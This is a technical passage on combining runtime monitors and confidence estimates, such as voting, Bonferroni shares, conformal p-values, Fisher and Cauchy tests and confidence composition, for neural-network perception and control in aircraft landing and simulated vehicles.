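An error that only one monitor catches appears in two of the three pair totals, so subtracting the full total twice from the sum of all three removes it. An error that two or three monitors catch appears in all three pair totals, so it is still counted once. The same formula works for the availability cost.

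| Rule | Errors caught | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 48% | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |
| Two of three | 12% | 0.025 | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| All three | 2% | 0.005 | 0.197 | 0.006 |
| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor alone | 20% | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |

Voting removes four fifths of the false alarms but also loses three quarters of the errors caught. The OMS monitor, which checks the detector's activations, does better by itself, catching 20% of the errors with nearly the same loss of availability.

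Voting would also violate the specification. About a fifth of the test images lie outside the approach cone, and a vote would accept the two thirds of those on which only the operational design domain (ODD) monitor raised an alarm. Voting would also do badly in severe noise, where the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejected every image and so stopped every error. A vote would stop an error only if one of the other two monitors also raised an alarm. The OMS monitor caught errors on 4.7% of the images, and the ODD monitor could have caught errors on at most the 20.5% that lie outside the cone. The detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images, so the vote would have stopped at most 31% of the errors.

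### When voting works

Voting suits monitors that are designed to detect the same problem. Suppose three independent monitors each falsely reject 5% of good images. In one design, all three check for fog, and each catches 90% of the errors that fog causes. In the other, only one checks for fog, and the other two raise alarms no more often on foggy images than on any others.

| Rule | False alarms | Fog errors caught by three fog monitors | Fog errors caught by one fog monitor and two others |
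|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 14.3% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 97.2% | 8.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 72.9% | 0.2% |

With three fog monitors, a lone alarm is probably a mistake, and a majority vote removes it while losing few real detections. The runway monitors are specialists, so a real threat produces a lone alarm, which the vote discards. Each also catches only about a fifth of the errors on ordinary images, so a majority of them rarely raise an alarm together. The figures for the fog monitors overstate their combined performance, however, because monitors built for the same purpose tend to make the same mistakes.

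A system can use both rules. An aircraft with three cameras could run the same input monitor on each, take a vote among the three, and reject the image if either the vote or any other monitor raises an alarm. The vote would work for fog, which affects all the cameras. It would fail if only the camera supplying the detector were defective, because the monitors on the two healthy cameras would outvote the third.

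### Dividing the limit among monitors

To keep the any-alarm rule within a limit, engineers have to make each monitor stricter. If monitor $i$ has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha_i$, then

$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) \leq \sum_i \alpha_i$$

however the monitors depend on one another. Five monitors at 0.2% each therefore stay within a joint limit of 1%. Statisticians call this Bonferroni's method. The shares don't have to be equal: a monitor for an especially dangerous threat could have 0.6%, and the other four 0.1% each.

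A monitor misses more errors when its false-alarm rate is set lower. For example, if a monitor's score follows a normal curve on good images and rises by three standard deviations under the threat it is meant to detect, it catches 75% of the affected images at a false-alarm rate of 1% but only 55% at 0.2%. Xue and colleagues warn that when many detectors share a limit, each can identify only extreme inputs. Even a monitor that seldom raises an alarm takes up a share of the limit and leaves less for the others.

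The approach-cone monitor doesn't need a share of the false-alarm limit if the limit applies only to good images inside the ODD, because the monitor never raises an alarm there.

### Putting scores on one scale

Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold, so counting alarms discards how far each score was from its threshold. An image that falls just short of the threshold in three monitors may be more suspicious than one that barely crosses it in a single monitor, but a rule that counts alarms would accept the first and might reject the second.

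Scores from different monitors have different scales, so engineers first convert them to p-values. Let $T$ be the score of a randomly chosen good image, with higher scores meaning more unusual. The p-value of a new image with score $t$ is

$$q = P(T \geq t \mid \text{good image})$$

A p-value of 0.01 means that 1% of good images score at least as high as this one. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever its p-value $q$ satisfies $q \leq \alpha$ has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$. The p-value is not the probability that the detector is right. A large p-value is not evidence that the detector is right either, because the monitor may not be sensitive to the problem.

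Nobody knows the exact distribution of $T$, so engineers estimate it from a calibration set of $n$ good images with scores $T_1, \dots, T_n$. The conformal p-value is

$$\hat q = \frac{1 + \#\{j : T_j \geq t\}}{1 + n}$$

If four of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, its conformal p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. The added ones count the new image itself, which keeps the p-value above zero.

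With $n$ calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. If five monitors share a 1% false-alarm limit equally, each can raise an alarm only when its p-value is 0.2% or lower, so they need at least 499 calibration images. With fewer, none of them could raise an alarm, however strange the image.

Engineers must also decide which images count as good. If they calibrate on all images from inside the ODD, the limit covers every alarm on those images, whether or not the detector was right. If they use only images the detector got right, the limit applies directly to the share of correct outputs that the system loses to alarms.

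### A test for any number of scores

Magesh and colleagues developed a test that combines p-values without assuming anything about how the scores depend on one another. To apply it with a false-alarm limit of $\alpha$, engineers proceed as follows:

1. Choose $K$ scores that tend to be higher on untrustworthy inputs.
2. Compute all of them for every image in the calibration set.
3. For a new image, compute the $K$ conformal p-values and sort them from smallest to largest, as $\hat q_{(1)} \leq \dots \leq \hat q_{(K)}$.
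4. Compare the $i$-th smallest with the threshold
$$\frac{\alpha\, i}{C K}, \qquad C = (1 + \epsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{1}{j}$$
5. Raise an alarm if at least one p-value is at or below its threshold.

Without the factor $C$, this is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. The thresholds rise with $i$, so either one tiny p-value or several fairly small ones can trigger an alarm. The sum in $C$ lowers every threshold enough to keep the false-alarm rate within the limit, however the scores depend on each other. The factor $1 + \epsilon$ adds a margin in case the calibration set is unrepresentative.

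With five scores, a limit of 1% and $\epsilon = 1$, the thresholds are as follows. The two images are invented.

| Rank of p-value | Threshold | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044% | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.088% | 0.12% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.131% | 0.13% | 35% |
| 4 | 0.175% | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.219% | 70% | 90% |

The test rejects image A because its third p-value is below the third threshold. It accepts image B, which has one score far more unusual than any in image A but is otherwise ordinary. Dividing the false-alarm limit equally among the scores, with the same margin, would give each a threshold of 0.1%, so the test would accept image A and reject image B. An alarm from a specialist monitor produces scores like image B's, so this simpler method may work better for a set of specialists. Magesh and colleagues also describe this method and give the same kind of guarantee for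 it.

The guarantee is that

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{good image, this calibration set}) \leq \alpha$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of calibration set. Earlier work mostly limited the average false-alarm rate over all possible calibration sets, and an aircraft operator with an unlucky set could find its own rate well above that average. The stronger promise takes far more data. By the conditions that Magesh and colleagues derive, five scores with a 1% limit, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 5\%$ require about 30,000 calibration images. The version with equal shares needs about 8,000.

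The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a test can stay within the limit and still miss every error. It also holds only for new images from the same conditions as the calibration set. If the calibration images all show dry runways, the guarantee does not limit the false-alarm rate on wet ones.

### Adding scores can hide a threat

Adding the scores and setting one threshold for the sum can be risky. Magesh and colleagues show this with two independent scores that follow a standard normal distribution on good images. They compare the sum with testing each score separately and raising an alarm if the smaller p-value is at most half the limit or if both p-values are at most the limit. The table gives the detection rates at a limit of 5%. The last row is an added case in which only one monitor responds to the threat.

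| Shift in the two scores | Sum of the scores | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 5% | 17% |
| (1, 1) | 41% | 32% |
| (3, 0) | 68% | 86% |

In the first row, the two changes cancel, so the sum has the same distribution as on good images and detects the threat no better than chance. In the second row, both scores rise, and the sum does better than the separate tests because two increases too small to trigger either test can together trigger an alarm. The better method therefore depends on how the threat changes the scores, which engineers often don't know in advance. The separate tests never do as badly as the sum does in its worst case.

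In experiments reported in 2022, Magesh and colleagues combined nine or eleven scores per network, using small photographs and two network designs that are now old. Most of the scores measured how far one layer's activations were from those of the training images, or how far the correlations among those activations were from their usual range. Another, the energy score, came from the network's output. They tested how well the combined scores detected images from other collections at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

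With one network trained on everyday objects, the combination detected 97.0% to 98.0% of the unfamiliar images, depending on the collection, while the best single method detected 92.3% to 96.0%. With the other network, it was clearer how much a single score's detection rate can vary between collections. The energy score alone detected 96.9% of the images from one collection and 42.4% of those from another, while the combination detected at least 94.5% from every collection.

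They also tried a vote, which raised an alarm when at least half of the scores crossed their thresholds. It detected 81% of a set of house-number pictures, while their test detected 97%. The vote may have missed more because different layers were good at detecting different kinds of pictures, though nobody had designed them that way. In the same network, several layers that picked out unfamiliar photographs from three collections were of little use on the house numbers, for which another layer worked better.

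Combining all the methods sometimes worked less well than using one alone. With one network, when the ordinary images came from a collection with 100 classes, the combination detected 70.8% of the house numbers, while one of its component methods alone detected 77.9%. All these results are for unfamiliar images, so they don't show how many of a detector's errors the test would catch. A false-alarm rate of 10% would also be far too high for a landing system.

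### Fisher, Cauchy and newer combinations

There are other ways to turn several p-values into one decision. Fisher's method adds their logarithms:

$$F = -2\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln q_i$$

It raises an alarm when $F$ exceeds a limit taken from the chi-square distribution with $2K$ degrees of freedom, which is about 23.2 for five p-values at 1%. The Cauchy combination uses

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \tan\big((0.5 - q_i)\,\pi\big)$$

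where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. For a limit of 1%, the alarm threshold is about 31.8. A very small p-value makes its term enormous, so the smallest ones dominate the total.

The next table applies both methods to invented images and compares them with equal shares and the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds. All four use five monitors and a limit of 1%. The last column gives the actual false-alarm rate if the five monitors are exact copies.

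| Method | One p-value of 0.1%, four of 50% | Five p-values of 5% | One of 0.1%, one of 99.9%, three of 50% | False alarms with five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | alarm | no alarm | alarm | 0.2% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | alarm | no alarm | alarm | 1% |
| Fisher | no alarm | alarm | no alarm | 9.8% |
| Cauchy | alarm | no alarm | no alarm | 1% |

In *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) also say that Fisher's method is good at detecting many weak signs, while Simes's test, which makes the same decision here as Benjamini–Hochberg, is good at detecting one strong sign. They add that uninformative monitors weaken both tests by making the alarm harder to trigger.

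The Cauchy method can let a very high p-value from one monitor cancel a warning from another, which is a safety problem. In the third image, one monitor's p-value is 99.9%, meaning that its score is extremely normal. The resulting term is large and negative, and it exactly cancels the strong warning from another monitor. A clear daylight image could cancel a warning based on the activations in this way, although its clarity is no evidence that the detector has read it correctly.

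Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent. If they come from five copies of one monitor, the method's false-alarm rate is nearly ten times the limit. Haroush and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating the combined score. They compute it for fresh images that were not used to train the network, then convert a new image's score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of those images. Because this treats the combination as a single score, the false-alarm rate stays within the limit on average over calibration sets, however the monitors' p-values depend on one another. An alarm at the 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration images, but an engineer who wants confidence that the rate holds for a particular calibration set needs many more.

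In 2024, Li and colleagues applied five such methods to the layers of existing networks. In one test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor accepted an average of 24.1% of unfamiliar images across five collections when it used only the last layer, 7.5% with Fisher's method and 9.5% with the Cauchy combination. With a different network and the energy score, both methods again did better than the last layer on average, but they did worse on images of house numbers. The monitor accepted 34.1% of these with the last layer alone, 40.0% with Fisher's method and 44.8% with the Cauchy combination, an increase that an engineer who looked only at the average would miss.

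Combining whole networks can add evidence that no layer of a single network contains. Xue and colleagues found images that only one network in their collection could identify as unfamiliar. On a benchmark of small photographs, their method accepted 3.8% of unfamiliar images as familiar, compared with 11.1% for the best earlier result. Their proof that the false-alarm limit holds assumes independent scores. They acknowledge that different networks may extract related features, but the limit still held in their tests. The method also identifies which networks triggered the alarm, which could help a system choose its response. However, each additional network needs computing time that an aircraft may not have.

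*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) proposes a newer rule that limits how far ordinary scores can cancel unusual ones. It converts each p-value to a z-value, which follows a standard normal curve on good images and is strongly negative on unusual ones. The rule adds the squares of the strongly negative z-values, up to a factor of ½, while positive ones count against an alarm only in proportion to a small constant $\epsilon$. The exceptionally ordinary score for the third image in the table would therefore reduce the evidence only slightly. Reehorst and Schniter report that their rule outperformed the methods of Fisher, Bonferroni and Simes, but they tested it on scores from a single type of network. Their derivation also assumes independent scores, which they don't expect in practice.

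### Joining a Gaussian monitor to a box monitor

One can also combine monitors that examine the same activations in different ways. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines a Gaussian monitor with the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues. The Gaussian monitor fits a normal distribution to each neuron's values and checks whether a new value is typical. The box monitor also accounts for which values occur together.

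A box monitor can reject images that a Gaussian monitor would accept. In the earlier example with two neurons, a Gaussian monitor would accept a new image with activations (0.15, 0.66) because each value is within one standard deviation of its neuron's average. The box monitor would reject it because no correct record combined a low first value with a high second one, and neither box contains the point.

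The Gaussian monitor helps when an outlier has stretched a box. Suppose a neuron's value lies between 0.6 and 0.8 in all but one of a thousand correct records, and is 1.5 in the other. If the clustering groups that record with the rest, the box extends to 1.5 and accepts a new value of 1.4. The outlier barely changes a normal curve fitted to the same records, and 1.4 lies about eleven standard deviations from the average.

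Dario and colleagues classify this hybrid as an out-of-model-scope monitor because its designers built it to catch model errors and evaluated it on that task. Its two parts do the same task using the same source of evidence, so they will probably raise many of the same false alarms, and rejecting on either alarm would reduce availability less than it would with unrelated monitors. They will probably also miss many of the same errors, so the hybrid can't replace a monitor that examines the image directly.

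### Learning the combination from examples

All the rules so far use only good images. If engineers also have examples of the detector's errors, they can train a small model to combine the scores. A simple version estimates

$$P(\text{detector wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 t_1 + \dots + w_K t_K)}}$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_K$ are the monitors' scores and training sets the weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ and the constant $b$. The system raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Engineers can calibrate that threshold on fresh good images, just as for any other score, so a learned combiner can keep to a false-alarm limit.

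The theoretical case for learning the combining rule is strong. If engineers know how the scores are distributed on errors and on good images, setting a threshold on the ratio of the two probabilities gives the highest possible detection rate at any false-alarm rate. In the model used by Reehorst and Schniter, this means weighting each score by how far the threat shifts it. They show that no single rule for several scores is best against every shift, so a rule that ignores the threat must detect fewer errors than the best rule for some shifts. A learned combiner can estimate the shift from representative failures. It can also ignore a useless monitor, avoid counting the same evidence twice when two monitors overlap, and learn to predict errors directly instead of detecting unusual images.

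The argument against learning the weights is that they reflect only the threats in the training examples. Magesh and colleagues describe an earlier detector by Lee and colleagues that used examples of unfamiliar images to weight the distances from several layers. Haroush and colleagues list it among methods that can become biased by relying on such examples and detect other kinds of input poorly.

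The runway results suggest how this could happen. On uncorrupted images, the OOD monitor's alarms carried almost no information about errors, so a combiner trained on those images would learn to ignore that monitor, even in severe noise, where it was the only one that stopped every error. Adding noisy images to the training set would fix this for noise, but not for a threat that nobody had thought to include. Dario and colleagues did not train a combiner, so the size of the effect is unknown.

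One precaution is to reserve part of the false-alarm limit for the individual monitors. In the earlier case with two normal scores and a 5% limit, suppose every training example is an error that raises the first score by three standard deviations and leaves the second unchanged. The combiner learns to use only the first score, so a new threat that later raises only the second does not change its output.

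| Rule | Known threat detected | New threat detected |
|---|---|---|
| Learned combiner alone | 91% | 5% |
| Separate tests | 86% | 86% |
| Combiner with 4% of false alarms, and each score with 0.5% | 89% | 68% |

The learned combiner gains five percentage points on the known threat but is no better than chance on the new one. Reserving a fifth of the limit loses about two points on the known threat and recovers most of the protection against the new one. This works only if the second monitor can detect the new threat, which no combination rule can ensure.

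Engineers can estimate the risk by leaving out one threat at a time. With the five runway corruptions, they would train the combiner on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each had been the unknown threat. They should again split the images by runway. If the combiner does worse on the left-out corruptions than separate tests do, the training examples are not varied enough to justify relying on it alone.

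## Combining probabilities when safety rests on several assumptions

The rules for combining alarms suit monitors that all check whether to reject the same image. In some systems, each monitor estimates whether a different condition holds, and the system is safe only if several conditions hold at once. For a landing aircraft, one monitor might estimate the probability that the noise in the measured position is within limits, and another the probability that the aircraft moves as the engineers' model predicts. Voting makes little sense here, because predictable motion doesn't make up for a noisy sensor. P-values don't fit either, because they measure how unusual a score is, not how likely a condition is to hold.

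Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, developed a framework for this case. It builds on formal verification, in which a program works out every state that a system could reach and proves that none of them is dangerous. The proof depends on assumptions about the starting state, the system's motion and its sensors, and nobody can be sure during operation that they hold. The framework has three steps:

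1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write a logical formula over them that guarantees safety whenever it is true.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate the monitor so that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies.
3. Combine the probabilities with a function that fits the formula.

### Writing safety as a formula

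Suppose the proof for an aircraft requires noise within limits ($N$), motion that matches the model ($D$) and at least one of two working cameras ($C_1$, $C_2$). With $\land$ for "and" and $\lor$ for "or", the formula is

$$\psi = N \land D \land (C_1 \lor C_2)$$

Two identities reduce any such formula to single assumptions and groups that must hold together:

$$P(A \lor B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \land B), \qquad P(\lnot A) = 1 - P(A)$$

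Engineers then need a combining function only for assumptions joined by "and".

A joint probability can reveal a risk that separate thresholds miss. If ten monitors each return a 0.95 probability that their assumption holds, all ten pass a threshold of 0.9, but if the assumptions are independent, the probability that they all hold is only about 0.6.

### Confidences of 0.9 and 0.8

Suppose the monitors return 0.9 for the noise assumption and 0.8 for the motion assumption, and safety requires both. If the assumptions are independent, the joint probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

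Without independence, we can still give a range. Both assumptions can't hold more often than the less likely one does, so the joint probability is at most 0.80. The noise assumption fails 10% of the time and the motion assumption 20%, so at least one of them fails no more than 30% of the time, and the joint probability is at least 0.70. For $n$ assumptions with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the range is

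$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - (n-1)\Big) \;\leq\; P(\text{all hold}) \;\leq\; \min_i p_i$$

The average of the two confidences, 0.85, lies outside the range, so it is wrong however the assumptions are related. It also overstates how safe the system is.

The next table shows how the relation between failures changes the result when safety requires both assumptions and when either is enough.

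| How the failures are related | Both assumptions hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| They are independent | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Noise fails only when motion also fails | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Turbulence might both shake the sensor and disturb the aircraft's motion. If safety requires both assumptions to hold, such a shared cause makes their joint probability higher than the product of their separate probabilities, so the product is a cautious estimate. Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation, but the opposite is true when safety requires both. The shared cause becomes a danger if either assumption is enough for safety. Assuming independence then gives a 2% risk that both fail, while the true risk could be 10%.

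For two required assumptions, the product of the confidences exceeds the lower limit by $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, which is 0.02 in this example. When there are few assumptions and the confidences are high, an engineer who doubts independence can therefore use the lower limit and get only a slightly lower result. With twenty assumptions at 0.95 each, the product is 0.36 but the lower limit is zero.

The range is valid only if each confidence is still correct when both are known. When a calibrated noise monitor returns 0.9, the noise assumption holds 90% of the time. But in the cases where the motion monitor also returns 0.8, the noise assumption might hold only 60% of the time, and the lower limit would then be 0.40. Testing each monitor on its own data can't detect this.

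### Measuring calibration

Let $M$ be the output of a monitor for assumption $A$. Ruchkin and colleagues use three measures of calibration error, the last of which they introduced themselves:

$$\text{Expected:}\quad \text{ECE}(M, A) = E\big[\,|P(A \mid M) - M|\,\big]$$

$$\text{Maximum:}\quad \text{MCE}(M, A) = \max_{p}\, |P(A \mid M = p) - p|$$

$$\text{Conservative:}\quad \text{CCE}(M, A) = \max_{p}\, \big[\,p - P(A \mid M = p)\,\big]$$

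The expected error averages the gap between stated and true probability over all outputs, and the maximum error is the largest gap. The conservative error counts only overconfidence, so a monitor is conservative if this error is zero or negative.

Suppose a monitor returns 0.9 80% of the time and 0.5 otherwise. The assumption holds in 88% of the cases where it returns 0.9 and 60% of the cases where it returns 0.5. The expected error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036. The maximum error is 0.10, but the conservative error is only 0.02 because the larger gap is an underestimate of the probability that the assumption holds, which is safe.

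A monitor can be well calibrated without being useful. One that always returned the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated, but it could never distinguish a safe moment from a dangerous one. The team therefore also reported the AUROC, which measures how well a monitor ranks good cases above bad ones.

They calibrated each monitor with Platt scaling, which adjusts an output $m$ to

$$m' = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(c \ln\frac{m}{1-m} + d\big)}$$

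Engineers fit $c$ and $d$ to examples in which they know whether the assumption held. A weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the fit penalises overconfidence, with 0.5 as the neutral value. Each monitor can have its own calibration data, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

### Five combining functions

Ruchkin and colleagues compare five functions for combining probabilities when all the assumptions must hold. The table shows each function for two monitors and its result for the earlier example.

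| Function | Formula | Result for 0.9 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $M_1 M_2$ | 0.72 |
| Weighted average | $w_1 M_1 + w_2 M_2$ | 0.85 with equal weights |
| Power product | $(M_1 M_2)^2$ | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | $1/(1 + e^{-w_0 - w_1 M_1 - w_2 M_2})$ | depends on the training data |
| Sequential Bayes | $C_{t+1} = C_t \cdot \dfrac{P(M_1, M_2 \mid A_1 \land A_2)}{P(M_1, M_2)}$ | depends on the data and earlier outputs |

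The weighted average gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less. This is a sensible way to combine estimates of one quantity, but here the monitors estimate different things. The power product raises each confidence to the power $n$ for $n$ monitors. Its result of 0.52 is also impossible as a joint probability, but the error is in the cautious direction.

Logistic regression and sequential Bayes need joint data, which record all the monitors' outputs together and whether the assumptions held. Sequential Bayes updates the combined confidence $C_t$ at every time step, based on how much more often the monitors' current outputs occur when all the assumptions hold than overall.

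The team proved limits on the expected error of the product and the weighted average for two monitors. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the monitors' maximum errors, then

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{product}} \leq \max\!\Big[4e_1e_2,\; \sqrt{\text{Var}(M_1)\,\text{Var}(M_2)} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2\Big]$$

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{average}} \leq e_1 + e_2 + \max\!\Big[e_1e_2,\; \max(w_1, w_2) - e_1e_2\Big]$$

With maximum errors of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in each monitor's output, the limit is about 0.14 for the product and 0.60 for an average with equal weights. The limit for the average can never fall below 0.5, because at least one of the two weights is always 0.5 or more. A monitor that always returned 0.5 would also be off by at most 0.5, so the limit for the average is not a useful guarantee.

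Both proofs require that the two assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known, and that each monitor uses all the relevant information about its own assumption. The limit for the product also requires that knowing the combined confidence does not make the individual outputs more variable. The team found this last condition hard to prove, but it held in all their experiments.

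The guarantee against overconfidence is weaker. If the product is $x$, each monitor must have returned at least $x$, and from this it follows that

$$P(A_1 \land A_2 \mid M_1M_2 = x) \;\geq\; \max(0, x - e_1)\,\max(0, x - e_2)$$

Even when the monitors are perfectly calibrated, a product of $x$ guarantees only $x^2$. For example, a product of 0.72 guarantees 0.52, which is the value of the power product. The weighted average has no such guarantee, because it can be high even when one confidence is close to zero.

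### From assumptions to actual safety

The combined confidence in the assumptions can underestimate the probability that the system will be safe. If the assumptions hold, the proof guarantees safety. If they fail, the system may still be safe, either by luck or because the assumptions were stronger than necessary.

Ruchkin and colleagues limit this gap by requiring that violations usually lead to failure. Let $e_{\text{model}}$ be the highest probability that the system is safe when it behaves in a way that the verified model doesn't cover, and $e_{\text{assume}}$ the highest probability that it is safe when the model covers its behaviour but the assumptions exclude it. If $M_C$ is the combined confidence, then

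$$\text{ECE}(M_C, \text{safe}) \;\leq\; e_{\text{model}} + e_{\text{assume}} + \text{ECE}(M_C, \psi)$$

Conservatism requires less because, if the verification succeeds under the assumptions, any limit on the conservative error with respect to the formula also limits the error with respect to safety, no matter how often the system stays safe when the assumptions are violated.

These conditions are hard to meet, even with an assumption that seems natural for the runway detector, such as "the aircraft is inside the approach cone". The detector was right on about 78% of the images outside the cone. If a correct detection counts as safe, $e_{\text{assume}}$ would be at least 0.78, and the limit on the expected error would be too loose to be useful. The conservative guarantee would also fail, because the detector was wrong on a fifth of the images inside the cone and no proof of its correctness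 exists.

### A car on a hill and a vehicle under water

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the framework on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. In the first, an underpowered car has to climb a hill within 110 time steps, which it can do only by first driving up the opposite slope to gather speed. They varied the starting position, the measurement noise and the steepness of the hill. One assumption was that the starting position and noise fell within a combination that the verification had covered. The other was that the car moved as it would on the less steep of two hills, with noise within fixed limits. They collected 196,449 samples from 2,002 runs.

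The second system is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's distance and heading were in the verified range. The other checked whether its last four observations matched the model of its motion. In a third of the runs, on average, a fin got stuck and limited how sharply the vehicle could turn. The test used 3,880 samples from 194 runs.

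In both systems, the formula was $A_1 \land A_2$. The team tuned the monitors and combining functions on a random half of the data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The table shows how well each output predicted actual safety with neutral calibration.

| Output | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: AUROC | Underwater: ECE | Underwater: CCE | Underwater: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
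| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.807 |
| Power product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.784 | 0.239 | −0.044 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |
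| Sequential Bayes | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.917 |

Every combination distinguished safe from unsafe moments better than either monitor alone. Monitoring a single assumption isn't enough. For example, the car's state monitor detected almost perfectly whether its assumption held, with an AUROC of 0.987, but it predicted safety with an AUROC of only 0.699 because the car could also fail on the steep hill.

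The calibration results are more mixed. A combination had a lower expected error than both single monitors in six of ten cases. For the underwater vehicle, the product's advantage over the state monitor was much smaller than the variation between test rounds. Violations of the assumptions usually led to failure, as the framework requires. The car was safe in 18% of these cases and the underwater vehicle in 6%.

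The product did better than the weighted average on every measure in the table, as expected from the theory. Sequential Bayes was best at ranking the underwater cases but was badly overconfident for the car. It may count the same evidence repeatedly, since successive outputs come largely from the same observations.

Squaring the product made it conservative for the underwater vehicle but more than doubled its expected error. For the car, squaring hardly changed the conservative error, because the overconfidence was in outputs between 0.9 and 1, and the square of a number close to 1 is still close to 1. The team also repeated the calibration with a heavier penalty for overconfidence ($\lambda = 0.8$). For the underwater vehicle, the product's conservative error fell from 0.184 to −0.080, but its expected error rose from 0.107 to 0.310. For the car, the product barely changed, because the motion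 monitor had become more conservative on average but less conservative in its most confident outputs, which matter most for safety.

Neither experiment involves camera perception. The car's controller receives noisy estimates of position and velocity, and the vehicle's controller receives heading and range to the pipe. A few equations describe how these measurements depend on the true state, but a camera image of a runway also depends on light, weather, paint and surroundings.

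### Estimating risk from hazards and barriers

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents a related method that starts from a hazard analysis instead of a proof. It estimates risk from a bow-tie diagram, with threats on the left, a dangerous event in the middle, the resulting accidents on the right, and barriers along the connecting paths. In the paper's simulated car example, the threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and a vehicle in the way. A camera-based neural network is the barrier against both. If it fails, the car approaches the obstacle too fast, and radar-based emergency braking is the last barrier before a collision.

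If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rates at which the threats occur and $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ the probabilities that the barriers work, the collision rate is

$$\lambda = \big[r_1(1 - b_1) + r_2(1 - b_2)\big](1 - b_3)$$

and the probability of at least one collision in time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. The monitors adjust the barrier probabilities during the drive. Each of three cameras has a detector for blur and another for blocked views, and a seventh monitor looks for out-of-distribution images.

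Multiplying the failure probabilities assumes that barriers fail independently. A shared cause of failure is dangerous because a collision requires every barrier on the path to fail. Suppose one pedestrian and one slow vehicle appear per minute, the network handles 90% of them, and the braking works 80% of the time. Assuming independence, the rate is 0.04 collisions per minute. If the braking always failed when the network did, the rate would be 0.2, five times as high. Heavy rain could cause both failures. Hartsell and colleagues make the braking probability depend on rainfall, so independence only has to hold among drives in similar weather. This reduces the problem but does not account for shared causes that nobody measures.

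They also combine the seven monitors' outputs as if they were independent. For $m$ outputs $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the probability that barrier $b$ works becomes

$$P(b \mid s_1, \dots, s_m) = \frac{\prod_{j} P(b \mid s_j)}{P(b)^{m-1}}$$

This formula can produce probabilities above 1. If the barrier works 80% of the time overall, and each of two monitor outputs raises that to 95%, the result is 0.95²/0.8, or about 1.13. The independence assumptions behind the formula can't all be true in this case.

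The method nevertheless gave informative estimates in 608 simulated drives. Its changing estimates fit the outcomes better than a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the average over all the drives, with a log likelihood of −709.8 compared with −740.7. Hartsell and colleagues call the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of one, so the evidence for the changing estimates is far stronger than a likelihood ratio of 30.9 would be. Estimates above about one collision per minute were too high, however. The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors increased the processing time per cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) reused the method for a self-driving car, with the estimated probabilities stored in lookup tables.

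Ruchkin and colleagues liken this approach to their own Bayesian function because both need either joint data from the monitors or strong independence assumptions. The approach is useful for perception because it doesn't require a formal proof of the camera-based network. However, its estimates depend on the hazard analysis having identified the path to the accident.

### Input quality, scope and operating conditions

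Uncertainty wrappers, a method from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, treat the quality of an input separately from whether the input falls within the model's intended scope. Scope here means the conditions engineers built the model for, much like the operational design domain, not the set of inputs the model gets right.

This separation allows a product without independence. Let $s$ be the probability that an image is in scope, and $q$ the probability that the model is right on an in-scope image of this quality. Then

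$$P(\text{model right}) \;\geq\; s\,q$$

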